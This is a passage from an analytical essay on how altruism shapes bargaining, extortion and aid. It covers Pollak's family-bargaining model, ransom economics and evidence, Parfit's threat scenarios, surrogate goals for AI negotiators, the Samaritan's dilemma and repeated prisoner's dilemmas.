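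Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, dropped this assumption. He considered two spouses who divide a fixed amount of consumption, and asked which divisions could result from bargaining under at least one *threat point*, his term for the disagreement point. If both spouses are selfish, every division that wastes nothing is possible, including one that gives everything to the husband, but altruism rules out the most lopsided divisions.

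Suppose that, if each could decide alone, the wife would keep 70 per cent and give her husband 30, and the husband would keep 80 and give her 20. She would rather have 80 per cent than 90 because 80 is closer to her ideal, and he would prefer this too because he would have more for himself. A 90–10 division therefore cannot be a bargaining solution, whatever would happen if they failed to agree. The same argument rules out every division that gives the wife more than 70 per cent or less than 20. Between these figures the spouses want to move in opposite directions, and the threat point still matters.

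One of Pollak's examples of such preferences is a utility function in which the spouses' shares are multiplied together. For this wife it would be

U = (her share)^0.7 × (his share)^0.3

At a 90–10 division, an extra pound for her husband adds nearly four times as much to her utility as an extra pound for herself. If her utility is instead linear, x + α(1 − x) with α below 1, a pound of her own is always worth more to her than a pound of his. She would then ideally keep everything, so her altruism rules out no divisions.

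In Pollak's result, a party with a very poor fallback is protected by its counterpart's altruism, not its own, which agrees with the straight-line calculation. If only the wife is altruistic, her share can range from nothing to 70 per cent. Her altruism removes only the divisions above 70 per cent, and she does not mind losing those because she would have given the excess away. The 20 per cent minimum in the example comes entirely from her husband's altruism.

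If both spouses are very altruistic, each argues for the other to get the larger share. For example, if the wife wants to keep only 40 per cent and her husband wants her to have 70, the possible divisions run from 40 to 70 per cent for her. Pollak calls this "excessive altruism", a term he takes from the economist Gary Becker, and thinks it has little practical importance. If both spouses want the same division, only that division is possible and they have nothing to bargain over. Pollak also shows that the main result holds when the household buys shared goods, such as a child's schooling. For any given amount spent on these goods, altruism rules out the most unequal divisions of the rest.

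The result holds for every theory of bargaining in which the parties never settle on terms that both would like to change, not just Nash's. Because it is so general, Pollak can say which divisions are possible but not which one the couple will reach. Becker's own model does predict a single division. An altruistic husband who starts with more than he wants gives his wife money until he reaches his ideal division, and she may not refuse the gift in the hope of a larger one. If she could refuse, she might get more than his ideal gives her.

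Pollak's evidence that altruism matters comes from nineteenth-century England. A wife could own little before reforms began in 1870, custody law favoured fathers, and England and Wales had fewer than 1,000 divorces a year until 1918. Selfish bargaining would have left such wives with very little, and Pollak argues that they often did better. He doesn't measure how much better, and altruism is not the only possible explanation. In earlier work with Shelly Lundberg, Pollak proposed that spouses who fail to agree fall back on customary gender roles within the marriage. If custom entitled a wife to support, even a selfish husband would have had to provide it.

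### When the counterpart doesn't know how much A cares

Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. If the armed group lacks that knowledge, a selfish agency negotiating with it has reason to seem deeply worried about raids.

The possibility of such pretence can make the talks fail. Suppose the group makes one final offer. It believes that the agency cares about the villagers (αk = 0.5) with probability p and is selfish with probability 1 − p. A caring agency accepts one third or more, while a selfish one accepts practically anything. The group can offer one third and be sure of keeping two thirds, or offer almost nothing and keep almost everything with probability 1 − p. It makes the low offer when 1 − p is above two thirds, that is, when p is below one third. If p is 0.2, one negotiation in five fails because a caring agency rejects the low offer. If the group knew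 the agency's preferences, it would offer enough each time.

The talks with the co-operative don't carry this risk, provided the agency can't be asked to contribute extra money, because both selfish and altruistic agencies accept any positive share there, however small. The concern that strengthens a party's position is therefore also the one that puts agreement at risk when the counterpart underestimates it.

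Two parties with this kind of concern can reach deadlock even if they know everything about each other. Suppose B also answers for people who are hurt by whatever B concedes, and that αk is 1.2 on both sides. Each then insists on at least 1.2/2.2, or about 55 per cent, so no division satisfies both. In general, no deal is acceptable to both parties if the product of their αk values is greater than 1.

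Views about fairness can have the same effect. Birkeland and Tungodden (2014) showed in *Fairness Motivation in Bargaining* that two parties who care strongly about fairness may fail to agree if they have conflicting views of what is fair. In their model, each party loses utility in proportion to the square of the gap between its share and the share it thinks fair. If both think they deserve 80 per cent and the weight on this loss is 10, for example, neither accepts less than about 56 per cent.

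Being principled can also limit what a party demands. Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu also studied people with what they call Kantian morality, who give some weight to how they would fare if the other side made the same demand. Such people are reluctant to ask for more than half, because two such demands would leave both sides with nothing. When nobody knows how moral the other player is and players of the same type behave alike, they found no equilibrium in which the more moral type gets more than half. Selfish players can get more than half if moral players are common enough and give morality a weight below one half. For example, if a fifth of the population is selfish and the rest give morality a weight of 0.25, selfish players can demand between about 56 and 57.5 per cent. They get this share when they meet moral players, but two selfish players who meet get nothing.

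### Altruistic buyers and sellers

In *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) uses a model of buying and selling to show that it often takes a great deal of altruism to prevent good deals from falling through. The seller names a price, and at the same moment the buyer names the most they will pay. They trade at the seller's price if the buyer's limit is at least as high.

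Even with full information, selfish traders can fail to trade. Suppose an item costs the seller 60 to part with and is worth 100 to the buyer. If the buyer offers nothing and the seller asks for more than 100, neither can gain by changing their own figure alone. An altruistic seller would accept the buyer's offer of nothing if α is above 0.6, because giving the item away costs the seller 60 and gives the buyer 100. In general, the deadlock disappears only if α exceeds the ratio of the seller's cost to the buyer's value. The seller's willingness to give the item away makes the trade possible but puts the seller in a very weak bargaining position.

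Altruism has less effect when the seller doesn't know what the item is worth to the buyer. The seller may then set a price that only the buyers who value the item most will pay, and lose sales that would have benefited both sides. Suppose the item costs the seller 40 and is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60 to the buyer. Each trader counts the other's gain at half the weight of their own (α = 0.5), and a buyer who values the item at 60 will pay no more than 50. If the seller asks for 100, they gain 60 half the time, for an average of 30. If they ask for 50, they always sell and gain 10, and the buyer gains 30 on average, which counts for 15. The total is only 25, so the seller still asks for 100.

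Rivero-Wildemauwe found that such outcomes can persist at any α below 1. His explanation is that an altruistic seller takes pleasure in the buyer's benefit, which works like a reduction in the cost of selling, and this reduction is largest for the buyers who value the item most. Altruism therefore makes it more attractive to serve the buyers a selfish seller would have served anyway.

He also considered cases where sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't. Suppose good items cost the seller 60 and are worth 100 to the buyer, while poor ones cost 20 and are worth 40. Selfish traders can trade both kinds only if at least a third of the items are good, because otherwise buyers won't pay enough to cover the cost of a good one. Altruism lowers this threshold, and when α is above 0.25, both kinds can be traded however rare the good ones are. But until α reaches 0.6, it remains possible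 that only the poor items will sell. If the poor items are worth less to buyers than to sellers, so that nobody should trade them, even a very high α doesn't guarantee that they stay unsold.

Kantian traders avoid the deadlock because they prefer not to ask a price that they would refuse to pay as a buyer. Rivero-Wildemauwe found that when buyers' values are private and every trade is worthwhile, even slight Kantian morality leaves only equilibria in which every buyer is served. An altruistic seller instead considers how the buyer will actually fare. If the buyer's limit is too low for a sale to be worth making, the altruistic seller has no reason to lower the price, and no trade takes place.

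## When caring about third parties invites threats

In the Nash calculations, the armed group's threat to burn the grain weakened an agency that cared about the villagers. Those calculations took the threat as given, but a group that wants money must first decide whether a threat is worth making. Kidnapping takes men, vehicles and somewhere to hide the victim. The group will spend money on these only if it expects the agency to pay, and the agency will pay only if it believes certain things about the group.

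### The argument in premises

Let A be the party that cares about a third party, and B its counterpart. The argument that A's concern invites threats runs as follows:

- Premise 1: A would rather concede than see the third party harmed.
- Premise 2: B knows this.
- Premise 3: A believes that B will carry out the threat if A refuses.
- Premise 4: A believes that B will hold back if A pays.
- Premise 5: A has not already bound itself to refuse.
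- Conclusion: B gains by threatening the third party.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises leave out what the threat costs B. A party that cares only a little about others may not be worth threatening. In the earlier ransom example, the villager loses 80 if the agency refuses, and the agency's α is 0.5, so it will pay up to 40. If seizing and guarding a villager costs the group 6, it can make a profit of up to 34. But if α were below 0.075, the agency would pay less than 6 and the group would lose money.

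B can usually make Premise 1 true by lowering the demand, since an agency that won't pay 50 may pay 30. The premise fails if conceding would hurt the third parties badly enough, as when the group demands to know where the villagers hide their grain. It also fails if A has an absolute rule against paying criminals.

Premise 2 is stronger than B needs, since a good guess will do. Suppose the group demands 30, and would spend another 4 on carrying out its threat if the agency refused. If p is the chance that the agency pays, the group gains on average when

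30p > 6 + 4(1 − p)

which means p must be above about 0.29. If a third of the agencies in the region would pay and the group can't tell them apart, it profits by kidnapping people connected with any of them. An agency therefore gains little by hiding its concern while many others like it are known to pay. Indifferent agencies suffer from this too, and the people seized on their account are in the worst position of all, because nobody will pay for them.

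Premises 3 and 4 concern what the group will do after the agency answers. A *credible threat* is one that the threatener would have a reason to carry out if defied, or would have no choice but to carry out. A kidnapper who kills his hostage can no longer collect a ransom for her, and one who frees her after payment can no longer demand more. But a group that kidnaps regularly has a reason both to kill when refused and to release when paid, because the next family will consider what happened to the last hostage when deciding whether to pay.

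Let q be the chance that the hostage comes to harm if A refuses, and r the chance that she comes home safely if A pays. Paying reduces the chance of harm from q to 1 − r, so A will pay a ransom R only if

R < αh(q + r − 1)

where h is again the harm to the hostage. With αh at 40, q at 0.8 and r at 0.9, the most the agency will pay is 28, and a demand for 30 fails. If q and r add up to 1 or less, the agency will pay nothing, however much it cares. An extortionist has to seem dangerous when refused and reliable when paid.

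Schelling's defences, such as a law against paying ransoms, are meant to make Premise 5 false. In *Paying Terrorist Ransoms*, Davis and Wilner (2022) reviewed 20 countries and found that public statements about ransoms often differed from private practice. A kidnapper who knows this will give little weight to a government's promise never to pay.

### Parfit's armed robber

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a threat by someone who can't be relied on to hold back. In "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He threatens to start shooting the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold within five minutes.

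Premise 4 is false here because the robber has a reason to kill the owner and his children even if he gets the gold, since they could tell the police the make and number of his car. But refusing is also dangerous, because the robber may shoot one child to show that he means to shoot the others. Doubting the robber's word gives the owner less reason to hand over the gold, but it doesn't protect the children.

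The owner has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it in front of the robber. He then asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he begs him to continue. The robber can no longer force him to open the safe, so his best course is to flee. The robber also has less reason to kill the owner, who is too irrational to write down the robber's license plate number.

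Like the father who gives away his fortune to thwart kidnappers, the owner still loves his children but uses the drug to make himself unable to concede. He takes it only after the robber has made the threat, but the robber hasn't committed himself to carrying it out and can still leave. If the robber had already made it impossible to back down, the drug might only have ensured that the children died.

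The owner also risks harming the children himself while he is mad. Parfit thinks this risk is small because the owner has no gun, and much smaller than the risk that the robber will kill everyone. Parfit concludes that it is rational for the owner to make himself irrational.

### Selfish people can be threatened too

One objection is that altruism may make little difference, because anyone who values their own life, health or property gives an extortionist something to threaten. A selfish owner in Parfit's story wouldn't have cared about the children, but the robber could still have tortured him.

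Caring about third parties can invite threats because it gives an extortionist more targets, and the extortionist can choose the cheapest. Suppose the agency's negotiator would pay 60 to escape harm to herself, but she lives in a guarded compound and kidnapping her would cost the group 70. If she is selfish, the group has no profitable target. If she weights others' welfare at α = 0.5, she will pay up to 40 for a villager whom the group can seize for 6. The group can always ignore the villagers, so having them as possible targets never makes it worse off. There may also be thousands of villagers spread over a valley, and the agency can't guard each one. Taking a third party hostage also leaves the person who has to raise the money free to do so.

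An extortionist cares how much the other side will pay, whatever its motive, so altruism makes less difference when a selfish party has its own reasons to want a third party safe. For example, a firm may need its kidnapped engineers back, and an elected government may fear its voters' reaction.

Modern Ghana's *Kidnapping for ransom in the Sahel* describes a large-scale change in kidnappers' targets, using records of nearly 58,000 violent events in 17 West African countries between January 2000 and June 2024. Most victims of kidnapping for ransom were Westerners until the end of the 2010s. As foreigners left the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, extremist groups turned to local civilians. Abductions and forced disappearances rose twenty-fold after 2017, when several militant groups there formed JNIM, a coalition linked to al-Qaeda.

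These local victims presumably have much poorer families than Westerners do, but kidnappers can reach them easily. The shift to local victims also complicates any claim that refusing ransoms reduces kidnapping, because a government that makes its own citizens less profitable to seize may lead kidnappers to seize other people instead. An altruist who cares about all potential victims can't count that as a complete success.

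### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit distinguishes threats from warnings. In both, one person says they will do something unless another person complies. It is a warning if doing it would hurt only the other person, and a threat if it would hurt them both. Parfit calls someone who always carries out their threats a *threat-fulfiller*, and someone who always ignores threats a *threat-ignorer*.

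His main example involves two selfish people who live on a desert island and can't deceive each other. One turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by repeatedly threatening to set it off he makes the other his slave. Killing the master wouldn't help the slave, because the bomb explodes unless the master regularly dials a secret number. The only limit on the master's demands is that he must leave the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would no longer lose by defying him.

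The slave can free himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. The master will see the change and know that if he made another threat, he would have to blow himself up. This works because the master didn't say in advance that he would disregard any such change. If he had said so, the slave would have had to defy a threat just to make the change.

Parfit then supposes that the master briefly forgets that the slave has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit says it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, but irrational to act on it for the sake of a coconut when he knew that doing so would kill him and benefit nobody.

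The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, holding that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that serves the person's interests, even when the act itself does not. Parfit replied to several versions of this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Gauthier first required only that the person had good reason to acquire the disposition, which makes it rational to die over the coconut. He later added that the person must still have reason to think that acquiring it made their life go better. In response, Parfit supposed that the disposition had already saved the slave's life once. It would then have been good for him on the whole, and Gauthier's rule would still require him to refuse the coconut, even with a rescue party landing on the beach.

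A third version depends on whether the disposition serves the person's interests at the time of the act. On this version, the slave could rationally hand over the coconut. But Gauthier also wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises, and Parfit argues that the third version would defeat his argument for that. Being trustworthy helps someone while they are making an agreement, but when it is time to keep it, they may do better by losing that trait just long enough to cheat in secret.

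Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, one can't consistently call the retaliation irrational. Parfit replied that the policy needs only the intention or disposition to retaliate. He considered the act itself an unwelcome side effect that contributes nothing to deterrence once deterrence has failed.

Parfit seems to be right about the coconut, which makes it hard to escape extortion by resolving to ignore threats. If someone expects to reconsider when a threat comes, and the threatener knows it, the resolution won't deter the threat. In response, Parfit suggests that people who can't hide their thoughts might have to make themselves believe, falsely, that ignoring threats is always rational.

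### Does concern for future victims solve the problem?

Parfit's verdict depends on there being no one else on the island. Refusing the coconut would be "disastrous for me and better for no one". Refusing a ransom may be easier to justify, because it could spare people whom kidnappers would otherwise seize later. If so, someone whose altruism is broad enough might be able to resist such threats without any drug or vow, because refusing does more good.

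Whether this works depends on what a ransom leads to. Keep the ransom at 30 and the villager's loss at 80 if the agency refuses. Suppose that paying leads to one more kidnapping in all, that the second victim suffers 10 in captivity, and that the agency ransoms her too for another 30. Suppose also that refusing leads to no further kidnappings. With an α of 0.5, refusing costs the agency 40 in its own terms, while paying costs

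30 + 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 65

so the agency refuses. Without the second kidnapping, it would have paid.

But an agency with an α of 1 still pays, because it now loses 80 if it refuses and 70 if it pays. If it pays, both hostages come home, so most of the loss from the second kidnapping is money, which matters less to an agency that cares more about people. So greater concern for others, spread equally over present and future victims, makes the agency more willing to pay.

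The result changes if ransoms finance violence. The table adds a loss to other villagers from the weapons that each ransom buys.

| What paying leads to | Agency pays if α is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.375 |
| One more kidnapping | 0.86 |
| One more kidnapping, and each ransom costs other villagers 20 | 2 |
| One more kidnapping, and each ransom costs other villagers 40 | Never pays |

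In the last row, paying does more harm than refusing, even without counting the money the agency would lose, so no degree of altruism would lead it to pay and the defence is complete. In the second row, the defence is only partial, because the most caring agencies remain exposed to threats.

Another difficulty is that few people care about everyone equally. A father might give his daughter's welfare a weight of 2 and a stranger's a weight of 0.05. He then loses 160 if he refuses. On the figures in the last row, he loses only 36 if he pays, made up of his own 30 plus 6 for everything that happens to strangers, including the next family's ransom. He will pay, and the strangers will bear most of the consequences.

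Even a party that cares about everyone equally may achieve little by refusing to pay a ransom. Kidnappers respond to how often people like their victim bring in money. If a hundred agencies work in a region, one agency's refusal barely changes that frequency, so the agency sacrifices a hostage for a very small reduction in future kidnappings. Kidnappers are more likely to notice a refusal by a government that decides for all its citizens.

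Broad concern also gives an extortionist more people to threaten, including those whose future safety gives the agency a reason to refuse. If the agency won't pay for one villager because paying would endanger two others later, the group can seize all three now.

### Evidence from ransoms

The argument for refusing concessions needs evidence that they cause kidnappings. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, examined records of terrorist kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each country made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the kidnapping rate to jump to a new level at particular dates. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 26 to 57 per cent more kidnappings over the whole period, depending on the group of countries. For 2001 to 2013,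 the estimates were 64 to 87 per cent.

According to *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), the researchers concentrated on the later years because the United States and Britain kept more strictly to their policies of refusal after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They identified eight countries, mostly European, known to make concessions. Todd Sandler, the senior author, described the result as "trading one for one", because each hostage freed through concessions leads to roughly one more kidnapping. If the second ransom has the same effect as the first, the eventual total is higher than in the table above.

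New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The American think tank used public sources to list 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. The largest group was 225 Americans, whose government refuses concessions. The list also included 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, whose government also refuses concessions. The paper attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

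These totals are weak evidence against deterrence. They aren't adjusted for how many Americans or Italians were living and travelling in dangerous places, or for how much the kidnappers wanted an American. Sandler also expected Americans to be the leading target whatever their government did, because terrorists seize them for publicity. His data recorded 84 Americans kidnapped after 2001, fewer than New America's list, which included victims of pirates and covered a longer period. If the estimated increase of 64 to 87 per cent applied to the United States, a policy of paying would have raised that number to between 138 and 157. Comparing countries' totals can't show whether those extra kidnappings would have happened.

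The study by Brandt and colleagues has the advantage of following changes over time. But governments did not adopt their policies at random, and wars after 2001 changed both where Westerners went and who wanted to seize them, so it is hard to be confident that concessions caused all of the increase. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), which covers 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, gives another reason not to rely on a single percentage. It found that the share of incidents in which negotiation succeeded had a nonlinear effect on later terrorism, so one more concession doesn't always make the same difference.

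New America found that 81 per cent of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups, excluding Britons, went free, compared with 33 per cent of Britons and 25 per cent of Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe and none of its four Americans. If ransoms explained the whole difference between Europeans and Americans, paying would raise a hostage's chance of release by 56 percentage points.

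Some of the difference must have other causes. The Islamic State had reasons to kill Americans that had nothing to do with money, and the numbers in some categories are tiny. France allows a comparison within one country, because its government decided in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths on New America's list, 12 came after an attempted rescue that year. But rescues are dangerous, so refusing to pay can't fully explain these deaths. France also kept paying some ransoms, including to the Islamic State in 2014.

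The two sets of findings can both be true, and together they pose a problem for the case for refusing to pay. Suppose kidnappers seize 100 citizens of a country that refuses. If these hostages fare as Americans did on New America's full list, about 43 of them will die, remain in captivity or disappear from the record. If the country paid instead, kidnappers would seize 187 people by Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate. At the 19 per cent average for all Western hostages, about 36 of them would meet one of these fates, slightly fewer than if the country refused. This rough calculation uses poorly matched data, but it suggests that deterrence alone may not justify refusal to someone who counts every hostage equally.

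The harm that ransoms finance could still justify it. Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga studied this harm in 2025, in work summarised in Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* Using records of attacks by JNIM and a rival, the Islamic State in the Greater Sahara, from 2017 to 2023, they compared the change in one group's attacks after it received a ransom with the change over the same period for a group that received none. In two instances, JNIM carried out more attacks, or more intense ones, in the 90 days after a payment. Two instances are very few, and Lohse and Nyga acknowledge that money from other sources, or an unobserved event, could have affected the attacks.

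In August 2026, Reuters' *A $50 million hostage ransom funded al Qaeda's Mali offensive, UN says* described a report by United Nations experts on a $50 million ransom that JNIM received in 2025. Three regional sources told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates had paid it. Ransoms for foreigners had usually been $4 million to $6 million. Most of the money went to fighters in the Sahel, and the UN experts said it "played a key role in financing the group's offensive across Mali". In April 2026, JNIM and its separatist allies attacked the capital and several towns, killing the defence minister. The ransom came to more than $6,000 for each of JNIM's 7,000 to 8,000 fighters.

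The UN reports don't explain how the experts traced the money, and JNIM might have attacked without it. But if the ransom paid for even a modest part of the offensive, it probably harmed far more people than it freed. The case seems to match the last row of the table, where an agency that cares about everyone affected refuses to pay.

Evidence that the same ransom encouraged kidnapping is weaker. allAfrica's *Sahel* reports that kidnappers seized five Indian expatriates in Mali eight days after the ransom, and suggests the payment may have been the catalyst. Eight days is a short time to hear of a ransom and plan an abduction, though it is possible. BBC News' *Kidnapping of foreigners soars in Africa's lawless Sahel region* (2026) reports 30 kidnapping events affecting foreigners by the end of November 2025, with a considerable increase in Mali and Niger over earlier years. Most of that period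 came before the payment, so the ransom can't explain most of the increase.

### Human shields

Someone who puts civilians next to a military target also exploits an opponent's concern for third parties, but doesn't have to threaten to hurt anyone. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq stopped thousands of foreigners from leaving. It moved hundreds of them, including Americans, Britons and Japanese, to military and industrial sites, so an American-led coalition would kill them if it bombed those sites.

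The shields therefore did not depend on Premise 3. An ordinary hostage-taker has to persuade people that he would kill, even though killing may be against his interests when the time comes. Iraq only had to leave the foreigners where they were. Unlike ransom demands, shields can also deter an opponent that has no altruism but follows a rule against killing innocent people.

Concern for future victims also helps less here. A military that bombs targets protected by human shields may discourage enemies from using shields again, but it has to kill the people currently used as shields itself.

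Iraq's gains were limited. Saddam Hussein got publicity when prominent visitors, including the former British prime minister Edward Heath and the boxer Muhammad Ali, went to Baghdad and brought some of the captives home, but he did not get the coalition to withdraw its forces. He released the remaining foreigners in December, and the bombing began in January 1991. The case doesn't show whether the shields would have prevented an attack, because the coalition was still assembling its forces for most of the time he held the captives.

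### Surrogate goals

The researcher Tobias Baumann has proposed a different defence for artificial intelligence systems that may one day bargain on people's behalf. Designers would give the system a *surrogate goal*, an additional aim of preventing something harmless, such as the manufacture of a metal sphere of one exact size. The system would be as willing to make concessions to prevent the sphere as to prevent the real harm an extortionist might otherwise threaten. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat.

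People can't easily give themselves a new concern of this kind, but designers might be able to build one into a machine. Suppose a system acting for the aid agency would pay up to 40 either to save a villager or to stop the sphere from being made. An armed group that only wants money has no reason to prefer seizing the villager. If making the sphere costs slightly less than a kidnapping, the group has a reason to threaten to make the sphere instead.

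The surrogate goal works only if the group knows about it and believes that the system will act on it. The system must also give in to threats against the surrogate as readily as it would have to the original ones. If it pays 40 for the villager but only 20 to prevent the sphere, the group will go back to kidnapping. The surrogate also would not deflect someone who wants to hurt the villager anyway, such as a terrorist who seeks publicity.

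Even a surrogate that works perfectly does not stop the extortion. If the group demands 30 and threatens to make the sphere, the system pays 30, just as it would have paid for the villager. It might pay more often, because making a metal sphere is cheaper than kidnapping someone and less likely to bring soldiers after the group. The villager is safer, but the agency's bargaining position is no better and may be worse.

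## Why altruists find it hard to withhold help or punish

The armed group had to threaten someone to get money from the aid agency. A party that needs help can get money from an altruist without a threat, by doing less for itself and waiting. The American economist James Buchanan named this problem in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, after the biblical traveller who helps an injured stranger. The dilemma is that recipients do less for themselves when they know the altruist is willing to help.

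### Buchanan's game

A helper decides whether to help, and a recipient decides whether to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's numbers, which rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the helper's ranking listed first.

| | Recipient works | Recipient idles |
|---|---|---|
| Helper helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Helper refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

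Whatever the recipient does, the helper does better by helping. The recipient can therefore count on help, and idles. The helper gets 3.

If the helper committed to never helping, the recipient would work, but she would get only 2. She needs to commit to helping him if he works and refusing if he idles. He would then get 3 by working and 1 by idling, so he would work and she would get 4. But if he idled anyway, she would get 1 by refusing and 3 by helping, so without a commitment he has no reason to believe that she would refuse.

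In what Buchanan called the passive version, the helper would rather keep her money if the recipient works. Suppose a village can grow food worth 80 by planting its fields, which takes effort worth 20. If it doesn't plant, the aid agency can feed it for 30. The agency's α is 0.5.

| Outcome | Agency's money | Village's welfare | Agency's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village plants | 0 | 60 | 30 |
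| Village doesn't plant, agency feeds it | −30 | 80 | 10 |
| Village doesn't plant, agency refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the planting season is over, the agency prefers feeding the village to letting it starve. The villagers know this and leave the fields empty. If the agency could bind itself in advance to refuse help, the villagers would plant, and the agency's utility would be 30 instead of 10. A less caring agency, with an α of 0.3, needs no commitment. Feeding the village would give it a utility of −6, so the villagers plant and the agency keeps its money.

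*Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* argues that altruism alone doesn't explain the dilemma. In Buchanan's first table, the recipient is happiest when he gets help and idles. If help costs the same whether or not he works, a helper who cared only about the recipient's welfare would prefer this outcome too. Buchanan's helper prefers him to work, so she must also dislike helping someone who makes no effort. In the village example, altruism is enough to explain the dilemma because idleness costs the agency 30.

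The same paper finds that more altruistic helpers are less likely to show what Buchanan called strategic courage, the willingness to accept the pain of refusing help now to get better behaviour later. According to the economics website ProMarket, Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" for this, and he looked to rules and institutions instead. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, note that he recommended institutions that don't require the helper to be personally involved.

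But help doesn't always discourage effort. Sescon describes a farming household that works four hours a day. If it receives more food than it lacks, it may cut its work to two hours. But if it has spare land and receives a small tractor and training, working eight hours may become worthwhile. In Sescon's data on Philippine households, gifts and remittances were generally associated with shorter working hours, but with longer ones among the hardest workers. A helper who can choose what to give may therefore avoid the dilemma without refusing anyone.

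### Why people save less when they expect a rescue

In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) studied how one person can take advantage of another's concern by acting first. Saving for old age is a standard example.

A man earns 100 this year and will earn nothing next year. A friend has 100 put aside for next year and cares about him with an α of 0.5. Each one's satisfaction from a year's spending is the logarithm of the amount, so an extra pound matters more to someone with less. If the man had no friend, he would save 50. But the friend will see what he has left next year, s, and choose the gift g that maximises

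ln(100 − g) + 0.5 ln(s + g)

If he has saved less than 50, her gift brings him up to a third of their combined money, (100 + s)/3, where s is his savings. Each pound he saves adds only 33 pence to what he can spend next year, because she gives him 67 pence less. He does best to save nothing, spend 100 now and receive 33 from her next year. If he had saved 50, she would have given him nothing.

The friend loses 33, and the man's spending is badly spread over the two years. If she could commit to giving him 33 and no more, he would spend 67 each year. He would be better off at the same cost to her, and she would be happier because she cares about him.

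A less altruistic friend would not have this problem. With an α below one third, she would give a man with no savings less than 25, so he would do better to save 50 for himself.

Alger and Weibull (2017) point out in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that when people count on each other's help in this way, everyone can gain from a commitment not to help. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security as a remedy, since someone who has had to pay into a pension can't reach old age with nothing. They also apply their model to organisations, where a department may overspend because it expects head office to cover the loss. The economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

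The problem can arise even if the helper has fixed the total amount of help. Glazer (2010) imagines a donor who will divide $10,000 between two people according to need. Each saves less to look needier than the other and get a larger share. If the government instead taxes the donor $10,000 and gives each recipient $5,000, neither can gain by saving less. An altruist may therefore prefer a compulsory programme to giving the same amount voluntarily.

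### Waste as a defence against exploitation

An altruist who expects to be exploited may give something up to try to prevent it. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that such defensive behaviour can leave everyone in a family worse off.

In the saving example, suppose the friend spends slightly more than 25 of her 100 before the man decides how much to save. She would now give him less than 25 if he had nothing, so he saves 50. This leaves her better off even if what she bought is worth only about 2 or 3 pounds to her. She would then have wasted most of the money, and both of them would have been better off with the fixed gift of 33. Hertzberg's *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households* describes similar behaviour in households whose members share their wealth and care about each other imperfectly. They save too little, and may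 buy durable goods that are hard to sell so that the others can't spend the money.

Bernheim and Stark also showed that a person may prefer a selfish partner. Povey (2014), in *The Limits to Altruism*, explains that the women in Bernheim and Stark's model care about their partner's overall happiness, which may depend on their own. Suppose a woman gets 2 from her own consumption and her husband gets 10 from his. Her happiness is the average of what she gets from her consumption and his happiness. If he is selfish, his happiness is 10 and hers is 6. If his happiness is likewise the average of what he gets from his consumption and her happiness, hers falls to about 4.7. Her low consumption makes him less happy, which makes her less happy. This result assumes that his altruism doesn't lead him to share more with her, and it disappears if she cares only about his consumption.

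### Cheating and punishment in repeated dealings

Bernheim and Stark's claim about punishment is more relevant to bargaining. They argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. But altruists also have less reason to betray someone, since they care about the harm it would do. Alger and Weibull worked out which effect is stronger in two repeated games.

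The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S. T is the largest payoff, followed by R, P and S, so a selfish player always does better in a single round by defecting.

The players meet again and again, and a *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the next round matters to them compared with this one. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. With two equally altruistic players, this strategy keeps them cooperating if two conditions hold:

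- They are patient enough: δ ≥ [T − R − α(R − S)] / [T − P − α(P − S)].
- They are selfish enough to carry out the punishment: α ≤ (P − S) / (T − P).

A higher α makes the first condition easier to meet, because each player cares about the other's loss from being cheated, but it makes the second harder to meet. If α reaches (T − R)/(R − S), neither player wants to cheat, even without patience or the threat of punishment.

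Alger and Weibull give two examples, both with T = 10 and S = 0. The table shows the discount factor that cooperation requires.

| α | R = 8, P = 4 | R = 6, P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | None needed | Grim trigger fails |
| 0.7 | None needed | None needed |

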